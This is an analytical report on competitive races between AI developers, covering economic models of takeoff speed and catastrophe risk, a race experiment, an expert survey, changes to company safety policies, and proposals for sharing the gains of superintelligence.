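If the developer halves its research share to 25%, √*x* is 0.5, so 2<sup>*T*/12</sup> must be 3.586 and *T* is 22.1 months. This delays arrival by only about four months, because the developer does more of the work later, when it has more compute.

So slowing progress a lot takes an enormous cut in capability research. Under Gan's common pace rule, each developer gives 0.06% of its compute to capability research, about an eightieth of what it gives to safety, and the period lasts 69 months. Even with research this close to a halt, the period ends that soon because compute grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime. It isn't obvious that anyone would keep buying chips at that rate while research had nearly stopped, and Gan lists the fixed growth of compute as a limit of the model.

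### Why rivals go too fast

The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. At full speed, *H* is 1.39 and the chance is 75%. Each developer weighs the hazard it would avoid by taking another month against what it would lose by the delay.

Under a common rule, all three developers arrive together, so a month's delay doesn't change who wins. It only postpones their profits, which makes them worth 0.25% less at an interest rate of 3% a year. The best rule for the developers as a group keeps slowing them down until another month would reduce *H* by no more than 0.0025.

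A developer in a race demands much more before it will wait a month, for two reasons:

- It wants the prize, which in the model is commercial leadership. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5 and raises its chance of winning from a third to 55%. Losing one month of head start costs it 2.5% of its expected payoff, on top of the 0.25% for postponed profits.
- It bears only part of the hazard it adds. A catastrophe would wipe out all three developers' profits, but each counts only its own, so it ignores two thirds of the damage and needs a reduction in hazard three times as large.

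A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if this reduces *H* by 3 × 2.75%, or about 0.083. That is 33 times what the common rule requires. The table shows what happens when Gan changes one thing at a time. (The 37 months come from putting his research share into the formula above.)

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
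| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The same, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common pace rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

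How much of the danger is due to the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest is removed before or after developers start counting all the hazard from their own research. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Removing it second accounts for only 39% of that improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the damage gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize.

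More safety work doesn't remove either cause. If every developer spent 25% of its compute on safety, racing developers would put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4.1% under the common rule with the same safety spending. If safety research became a quarter more productive, racing developers would speed up, which would cancel about a quarter of the gain. This is why Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

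### When one developer slows down alone

Suppose one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two are free to set their own levels. In Gan's model, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. A milder cut to 10% by one developer achieves a similarly small share, lowering the risk to 68%, while a common limit of 10% would lower it to 52%.

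Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful about setting an example. In their model, as UChicago Harris explains it, a firm that can convince its rivals it will go slower and spend more on safety should lead them to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan found that a little restraint can instead make rivals speed up. Among *N* evenly matched developers, rivals speed up if the prize is worth less than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps whether it wins or not, and slow down if it is worth more. That threshold is 3 times for three developers and 15 times for five, so a company that slows down in the hope that others will follow takes a bigger risk in a crowded field.

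In both models, having more developers is more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed stock of resources among more firms, whereas each new developer in Gan's model brings its own compute. If each one also brings its own share of the hazard, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan tried. Bueno de Mesquita also thinks this kind of race helps explain why companies ask for regulation. An industry-wide rule relieves each company of the pressure to keep up, so companies may want one even if they aren't especially public-spirited.

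### What Gan's numbers can support

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% and the figure he used to set how fast safety research reduces danger all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is also an assumption. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing developers end up at 50%, so the model can't be evidence that the contest is that strong. It shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race if the danger were this great.

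No strength of contest would make developers choose the assumed 50% speed if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. In a shorter takeoff, the same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each month near the end is more dangerous and hurrying through avoids more risk. When the chance of catastrophe is that low, the danger is so small that developers would go faster than 50% even with no prize to win.

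This second limit matters because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though they don't cover a race at full speed, where the danger should be higher. If the risk is 25%, a common rule would still cut it to 3.8%, but the contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%. If the risk is 15%, the contest accounts for 35% of the improvement even when Gan removes it first. People who think the danger is small therefore have less reason to blame the contest, and should worry relatively more about the damage that developers leave out of their calculations.

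The model also holds each developer's research share constant, so it can't represent Bostrom's plan of going fast and then pausing. It therefore probably overestimates the delay needed to reduce the hazard. Three quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the last three months, so a limit that applied only near the end might avoid much of it with far less delay.

### When rivals can see and respond

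A developer in Gan's model also can't react to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the better of the two systems is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate *β* with its rival's. What happens depends on how large the hazard is:

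- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms always race. This expression is the extra profit growth that they get from both racing instead of both keeping pace with safety, and a smaller hazard isn't enough to put them off.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race can't last.
- In between, each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to do the same.

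In one example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. The leader is slightly ahead of its rival and exactly level with safety. Racing from the start gives the leader a payoff of 0.345. Slowing down gives it 0.340 if the rival catches up and then races on, but 0.37 if the rival catches up and then slows down too. So the leader should race in the first case and give up its lead in the second, although it starts from the same position in both.

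This qualifies Bostrom's argument. A leader needs a lead to pause safely if the follower will race ahead after catching up, but not if the follower will stop too. Stopping together works only when safety isn't too far behind. Otherwise the wait is so long, and so dangerous in itself, that the leader prefers to keep racing and hold its lead. Faster safety research therefore makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, a more encouraging result than Gan's.

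Each firm also has to notice in time if the other breaks away. If internal progress stays hidden for six months and *g* is 0.5, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months' progress at top speed before its rival can respond. It keeps that advantage afterwards, even if the rival then races too. The longer the delay, the more tempting this is. (These firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.)

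The value of stopping also depends on where the danger comes from. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a system that is ahead of safety remains dangerous during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh assume in their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, that only development is dangerous, so a firm that stops can keep earning money from what it has built without further risk. Gan assumes that the two sources contribute equally to the danger when development runs at full speed. If a finished system is dangerous even while its makers are only studying it, and they cannot confine it well, Bostrom's final pause is less valuable than it seems.

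### Does openness make the race better or worse?

Bostrom thought that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, and more of them will be near the front. Similarly, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found in an economic model that firms are more likely to deploy too early, in order to be first, when their technologies are more alike, although firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

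Gan reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that developers slow down to the same pace as under the common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately. Nobody can get ahead, because each discovery speeds up everyone equally. A developer's research therefore brings its own profits forward only in the same proportion as it adds to the shared danger. Without publication, the developer would get the whole benefit of its speed while ignoring two thirds of the damage.

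Bostrom and Gan disagree mostly because they have different degrees of openness in mind. Partial openness shortens leads, which gives the leader less time to stop, while being first is still worth a lot, so Bostrom's worry applies. Complete and immediate openness removes the contest to be first. Gan himself says that delaying publication or keeping some research private restores part of that contest. A company that releases a model months after training it and keeps its newest methods to itself is therefore still in the situation Bostrom describes.

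Even complete openness might not have the effect Gan describes. His result covers a fixed group of identical developers who all stand to lose the same amount, and it leaves out foreign rivals who could also read the findings. Bostrom worried about a large pool of developers with at least one reckless member, and publishing everything enlarges the pool. A developer with much more compute than the others could also use the shared findings to build a larger system first.

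The developers in Gan's model also have no other reason to do research, and their research falls almost to zero under openness. Bostrom listed several reasons that would survive openness. Companies do research partly so they can understand other people's research or sell services that go with it, and researchers publish to build their reputations. He thought a general rule of openness could either speed up progress or slow it down. Bostrom's view seems closer to the truth for the partial openness that companies actually practise.

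What developers are open about also matters. Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods and being open about goals were plausibly good, and neither does much to help a follower catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's result is a reason to be open about how capable unreleased systems are, because each firm can then see whether the other is holding back. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses risks from companies' internal AI systems, could track these capabilities from inside each company. Rivals would then learn what a developer's systems can do without learning how to build them.

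## Evidence that competition makes developers less careful

There is much less evidence on how people and companies behave in a race than theory about how they should. The evidence consists of one experiment designed around AI, a survey of experts, and what companies have written and done.

### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people online to play a version of the race that Han and colleagues had simulated. They analysed data from 338 participants, 44% of them South African, with an average age of 28. Each participant played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy".

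In each round, both players simultaneously choose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each player earns 1 unit for the round if both choose safe and 2 units if both choose unsafe. If only one chooses unsafe, that player earns 2.4 units and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a game takes nine rounds on average. When the game ends, the player with the most steps gets a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

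A player who develops unsafely may have a setback and lose everything, but only if they win or tie the race. Their chance of a setback is then the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows the expected earnings of players who never change their choice, and how often participants actually chose unsafe after the first round.

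| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

In the two riskier groups, players would have done much better if both had always been safe, but they still chose unsafe more than half the time. A player can gain by doing so, because against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. Complete safety is therefore unstable for the same reason as in the 2013 model.

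Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's taste for risk would affect how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction came true. They measured taste for risk by having participants pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble didn't significantly predict unsafe play. If anything, people who picked riskier gambles played unsafe slightly less often. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, was less careful than the other two, but the difference was no longer significant once they allowed for nationality and other personal characteristics.

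The rival's last move was a better predictor. For someone with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after both they and their rival played safe, the main analysis implies a chance of about 65% if the rival had played unsafe instead. In a second analysis, which allowed some pairs to be generally less safe than others, the chance is only 57%, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

The paper's title refers to a different result, that people who fall behind take more risks. This result is fragile. After a round in which both players were safe, someone who would choose unsafe 50% of the time when level would choose it about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. The effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what people did in the first round (*p* = 0.113). For people who had just played unsafe, the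 estimate is reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again. This may be because people inclined to play unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from the effect of character.

### What the experiment can show about companies

The most important limitation is that every participant had a rival and no group played for a smaller prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Some of it was probably due to the higher pay that unsafe choices earned in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han cite older contest experiments in which people often took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they were unlikely to win, but those results depended a lot on the details of the contest.

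The results about rivals' moves and positions also come from analyses the researchers devised after seeing their predictions fail. They describe these results as associations, not as causal effects of one move on the next.

The risk in the game also falls only on the winner, whereas coming second would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. In the 90% group, a player facing a rival who is always unsafe does best to stay half a step behind, which earns about 17 units, compared with 7 for matching the rival throughout. Companies also differ from the participants in having a board, a reputation and lawyers, and far more than £2 at stake. A company could be more careful than the participants because it has more to lose, or less careful because the prize is much bigger.

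The experiment is reasonable evidence that ordinary people who aren't especially fond of risk will often take risks in a race, and weaker evidence that they copy a rival who does. We can learn little from it about how often a company would take such risks.

### What experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

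One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts expected an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 over the next five years. This tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%).

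If companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the figure fell to 7%. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about the same number of points, but it started higher and ended at 12%. So the experts seem to have thought competition was one of the more fixable serious risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that they didn't define the efforts further, and that different experts may have imagined different policies.

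The study's definition of catastrophe is also much broader than human extinction. It includes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general because some members had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. When all the experts chose their three biggest worries from the full list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

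A more basic problem with the study is that the definition the experts received already included the claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. Their answers show how much harm they expected from this, but they aren't independent evidence that competition makes developers careless.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies' own safety policies are better evidence. They set out which safeguards a company will put in place as its models become more dangerous, and in several of them the company names competitors as a reason to do less.

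On 15 April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

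The conditions set some limits, but they still let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second or third like it may add little to the overall risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also indicate in their policies that they consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose.

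Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a central promise from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it reached a new level of capability without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this promise was never unconditional. A footnote in the original allowed exceptions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now commits itself to a modest set of safeguards whatever others do, and lists the stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

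Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives almost the same reason as Bostrom. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

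Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that a company acting alone might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. For example, the highest security standard RAND describes can't currently be met, and meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company with no competitors would still have had some of these problems.

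Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
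- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The first promise makes caution depend on having a lead, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument. The second resembles the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Neither covers the situation that worries people most, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this is not a commitment.

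Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change, because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to think that dropping the promise openly was better than keeping one that Anthropic probably wouldn't have honoured. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, made a similar point about honesty, but said that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent in return.

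These documents show that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but they are weaker evidence that it affects what companies do. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and wrote that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen". A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons could also use competition as an excuse.

### Shorter testing

Shorter testing before release is one possible sign that competition is making companies careless. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, when testers had months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. The Decoder also mentioned reports of much shorter safety reviews at OpenAI.

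OpenAI gives a more innocent explanation for changing how it tests. In its April 2025 update, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A small improvement to a model that has already been through long tests may need less testing than a new model. But this is not very reassuring if some dangers take months to find, no matter how many automated tests can be run in a day.

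Anthropic has described the same difficulty. It supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people make biological weapons, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Less frequent testing isn't always a sign of less care, however. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

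Nobody has published a consistent record of how many days each company spent testing each model. With such a record, researchers could check whether companies test for less time when a rival is about to release a model.

### Companies that held back

Companies have also delayed or restricted releases. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it released progressively larger versions until November. OpenAI had few close competitors at the time, so this shows that companies can be cautious, but not that they will be cautious under competitive pressure.

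Anthropic's first Claude model is a better test. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the model in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage for most of a year, which is hard to explain if companies always race, but it began offering Claude to the public once the gap between the model and publicly available systems had narrowed.

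In May 2025, without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against theft of its models and against their use for chemical and biological weapons. It later said that the cost to the company had been reasonable. Some other companies then adopted similar filters for dangerous biological requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had them. This pattern, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top", supports Brundage's view that competition can reward safety, at least when the precautions are affordable and don't delay a release for long. The precautions that matter most near superintelligence may be expensive and cause long delays.

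Carelessness can also have causes other than competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference separately from race dynamics. It reproduces a summer 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, in which none of seven leading companies scored above a D for its preparations to manage existential risks. A company might get a bad grade because it is afraid of falling behind or because it doesn't take the danger seriously, and removing its competitors would help only in the first case.

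### Is the race partly a story?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Developers and governments that believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners and distrust offers of cooperation, and rivals who see them hurrying conclude that they must hurry too. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this argument to the United States and China. He argued that American talk of a race to superintelligence went beyond the evidence that China was in one, and that acting as if there were a race could help start one.

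People usually reply that the competition is real, because the leading companies keep overtaking each other, Chinese developers are close behind, and customers and investors notice who is ahead. These facts are convincing evidence of commercial competition, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes in strategy. The same facts are weaker evidence of a race between states to superintelligence, since a Chinese developer can sell better models than an American company without any plan to dominate the world.

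Anthropic's revised policy fits both views. The company has real competitors, but it weakened its promise because of what it expected them to do. If others respond by weakening theirs, as Williams and Freund fear, Anthropic will have helped to cause the behavior it expected. The Allies' mistaken belief about the German bomb had a similar effect in Bostrom's example. A false belief about a rival can cause as much haste as a true one, but the problem is easier to fix, because good information about the rival's actions may be enough.

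### How strong each kind of evidence is

The strongest evidence supports the narrowest claim, that rivals affect what companies promise. Companies have said so in dated public documents and given their reasons, and these statements are embarrassing enough that they are unlikely to be mere publicity. The evidence that competition has shortened testing is moderate at best, because it comes mostly from insiders at one company and faster development would explain some of the same facts. The counterexamples are well documented but few, and in most of them either competition was weak or the precautions were only a small burden.

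The experiment is weak evidence about companies, but it is some evidence that people don't have to be unusually reckless to behave like the teams in the models. The Delphi study is even weaker evidence of cause and effect, and is more useful as a measure of how seriously specialists take the problem.

None of this evidence shows how large the effect is. Measuring it would require comparing the same company's precautions when rivals were close and when they were far behind. The Claude case comes closest to such a comparison, and although it is a single case, its outcome matches what the theory predicts.

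## Why sharing the gains would weaken the race

A developer that expects to do far better by winning a race than by losing it has a reason to take risks to win. If the winner had to share a good part of its gains with the others, losing would be less bad, and developers would have less reason to take risks to avoid it. Sharing would also give the losers a bigger stake in safety, since a disaster would destroy their share too.

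Gan tested how much this matters by changing the prize in his model of three racing developers. Each developer keeps some value if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets the prize. In his main case, the prize is half of the industry's total value, so the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser. If the prize is only a quarter of the total, the winner ends up with twice as much. Racing developers then put 8.4% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, the takeoff period lasts about 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. To shrink the prize this much, the winner would have to hand over a quarter of what it ends up with in the main case.

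The inputs here, as in the rest of his model, are illustrative. Even if the developers split the gains equally, the risk would still be 12%, twice what it is under a common pace rule, because each would still ignore most of the damage it could do to the others. A smaller prize also makes it harder to lead by example. In the main case, rivals don't react if one developer slows down slightly, but with the smaller prize they speed up a little.

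### Other reasons to share

In their paper on desiderata, Bostrom and colleagues gave three reasons for sharing the gains, but they didn't present any of them as a way to weaken a race.

One reason to share the gains is fairness. Everyone alive would bear the risk of a failed superintelligence, whether or not they had agreed to it. They gave the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger, and so should get some of the benefit if things go well. They generalised this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially when the victims could not be compensated afterwards because they would be dead. They warned against applying the principle so strictly that it discourages useful experiments.

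This is a good reason to share, but paying the girl does little to slow the race because she isn't in it. A developer's incentives change only if the developer, or someone it cares about, gets something when the developer loses.

Their insurance argument applies more directly to the competitors, and it helps explain why Bostrom wanted a deal while nobody knows who will win. An extra million dollars matters less to people the richer they are, so most parties would benefit from agreeing in advance that the winner will share, for the same reason people insure their houses. Bostrom and colleagues thought the same was plausibly true of power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own.

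The remaining reason is that the gains could be so large that a small fraction would satisfy most of what people want. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a world in which 5% of output gives everyone $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would cost about $304 trillion a year, nearly four times world output in 2017. Total output would therefore have to be about $6,000 trillion, which is 75 times the 2017 figure of $81 trillion, or roughly 50 times the $128 trillion figure that adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

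Growth on this scale takes about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that once machines have human-level intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

If a state in such a world were rich enough to give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, giving that 0.1% instead of nothing would matter far more than giving 10% instead of 1%. Bostrom and colleagues called this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It would remove one reason to fear losing the race, the prospect of poverty. Whether it would also remove the desire to win depends on how much the competitors want beyond a comfortable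 life.

### How much a share lowers enmity

The 2013 race model can quantify this. For a team that wants only wealth, enmity (*e*) is 1 minus the ratio of how much the team values the loser's share to how much it values the winner's.

The following illustrative calculation is original to this report. As in the earlier examples, there are two teams and *µ* is 0.5. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units and the winner has to give 10 of them to the loser. Enmity is then *e* = 1 − *u*(10)/*u*(90), where *u*(*w*) is how much a team values *w* units of wealth.

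If teams value wealth in proportion to its amount, enmity (*e*) is 1 − 10/90, or 0.89. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk of disaster falls only from 75% to 72%. If the value of wealth instead levels off according to the formula *u*(*w*) = *w*/(*w* + 1), one unit gives a team half the satisfaction it could get from wealth, 10 units give it 91%, and 90 units give it 99%. Enmity then falls to 0.08 and the risk to zero. The table adds a case in between, in which the value of wealth keeps rising but ever more slowly.

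| How teams value wealth | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the three below, but the loser gets nothing | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| In proportion to its amount | 0.89 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| Ever more slowly, as ln(1 + *w*) | 0.47 | 47% | 77% | 64% |
| Levelling off, as *w*/(*w* + 1) | 0.08 | 0% | 69% | 15% |

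By the same formula, ignorant teams choose total safety if the loser gets at least about 43% of the prize, assuming they value wealth in proportion to its amount. If the value they place on wealth levels off as the amount grows, about 3% is enough.

The prize must also be huge for a small share to reassure the loser. If the prize is 1 unit instead of 100, a 10% share lowers the risk only from 75% to 69%, even for teams whose wants level off, because 0.1 units leaves the loser far from satisfied.

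When each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster stays at 69% even though the teams barely mind losing. A strong team that takes many more precautions might let a weaker, less careful team win, and both could then die in the resulting disaster. Sharing the gains makes a team less eager to win, but it doesn't make the team trust its rival to be careful.

### When the gains are enormous

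Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the argument from abundance in more detail in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). The title combines "utopian" with "Pareto", as in "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

Suppose two parties each own half of everything today. If the total stays fixed, one can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to fight for more than half. An even split makes each party 1.5 times as rich as it is now, while a party that grabs 90% becomes 2.7 times as rich. If the total grows 1,000-fold, an even split makes each party 1,000 times as rich, and a party that grabs 90% becomes 1,800 times as rich. Drexler argues that, from where the parties stand today, getting a good share of the growth matters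 far more than the difference between 1,000 and 1,800.

Trying to grab more also risks a conflict that could destroy the gains. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a party, and a failed grab leaves it no richer than it is now. With 50% growth, the party should prefer trying to grab 90% of the total wealth to an even split if the chance of failure is below 59%. With 1,000-fold growth, the chance of failure has to be below 8%. If failure means death, the acceptable chance is lower still.

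Drexler thought that even this measure of value makes greed look too attractive. It treats a gain from $100 million to $200 million as worth as much as a gain from $100,000 to $200,000, but most people with an ordinary income would care much more about the smaller gain. He concluded that the value people put on an outcome depends on their circumstances when they choose.

This makes the argument sensitive to timing. It works if leaders foresee the whole expansion and make one decision about it. If they instead make a series of decisions as growth arrives, each decision is about the next 50%, and the incentive to grab a larger share comes back every time. Companies that compete for customers every quarter seem closer to the second situation. Drexler said the benefits depend on people understanding the prospects beforehand.

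### What is harder to divide

All of this assumes that the competitors mainly want things that money can buy. Bova and colleagues stated this assumption when they added a sharing promise to the 2013 model. The winner has to be able to split up the prize and hand over parts of it. They thought the prize could be market share or economic power as well as profit, but people also race for several things that can't be shared this way.

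Status is the most obvious example of a gain that can't be shared, since only one developer can be the first to build superintelligence. Drexler accepted that concern for relative position limits his argument, but thought vast wealth would soften that concern because everyone could have a high standard of living despite large inequalities. He was less hopeful about people who want power over others.

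Some conflicts of values are also hard to resolve with money. Epsilon-magnanimity covers only aims that nobody much objects to except because of their cost. If one government wants a certain kind of society to exist and its rival wants it not to exist anywhere, no amount of growth can satisfy both. They might still settle for each living as it likes on its own territory.

Other aims can absorb any amount of resources. The summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 28* mentions that people's wants may level off less in the future than they do now, because wealth might buy extra years of life instead of entertainments they have no time to enjoy. An idealist might want as many happy lives as possible, and Bostrom and colleagues roughly estimated that the stars within reach could support 10<sup>35</sup> human lives. Such a person would value half of those stars about half as much as all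 of them, so the table's row for proportional value applies, and a 10% share hardly helps.

So a developer with a grand vision for humanity may be harder to satisfy than one that wants to get rich, but only if its rivals have a different vision. Two developers that both want as many happy lives as possible should hardly mind which of them wins, whether or not they share the gains.

Security is probably the most important exception for states. According to Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, the most significant supposed benefit of racing is a lower risk that an adversary gains a *decisive strategic advantage*. This is a position strong enough that its holder could dominate the world if it chose to. A state that fears a rival will gain such an advantage won't be satisfied by a promise of income, since the rival could then stop paying or do much worse.

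Dung thinks racing is a bad response to the fear that an adversary will gain a decisive advantage. It isn't obvious that the winner of a race would gain one. Cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could also prevent an adversary from doing so, at a much lower risk of catastrophe. If Dung is right that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, wealth makes up more of what is at stake, so sharing it does more to weaken the race. But a government that expects the winner to dominate will race even if it's wrong.

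### Why Bostrom added influence

This is a good reason for Bostrom's 2017 advice to share influence as well as benefits. His slides don't explain the advice, but his later paper with Dafoe and Flynn gives some of the background, describing two ways superintelligence could upset the present order. Wealth and power could become more concentrated, in the extreme case in a single state, organisation or person. They could also change hands, so that those who are powerful now are no more likely than anyone else to be powerful later.

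A large payment from the winner wouldn't protect today's great powers from either of these. China or the United States could become many times richer and still lose control over its own future. Bostrom and colleagues therefore wanted power to stay fairly widely spread, at least enough for individuals to keep control of their own lives. They also wanted enough continuity to prevent unnecessarily large shifts in who holds wealth and power.

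Influence also helps protect the losers' share of the wealth. With a say in how the winner uses superintelligence, they can object if the payments stop instead of depending on the winner's goodwill.

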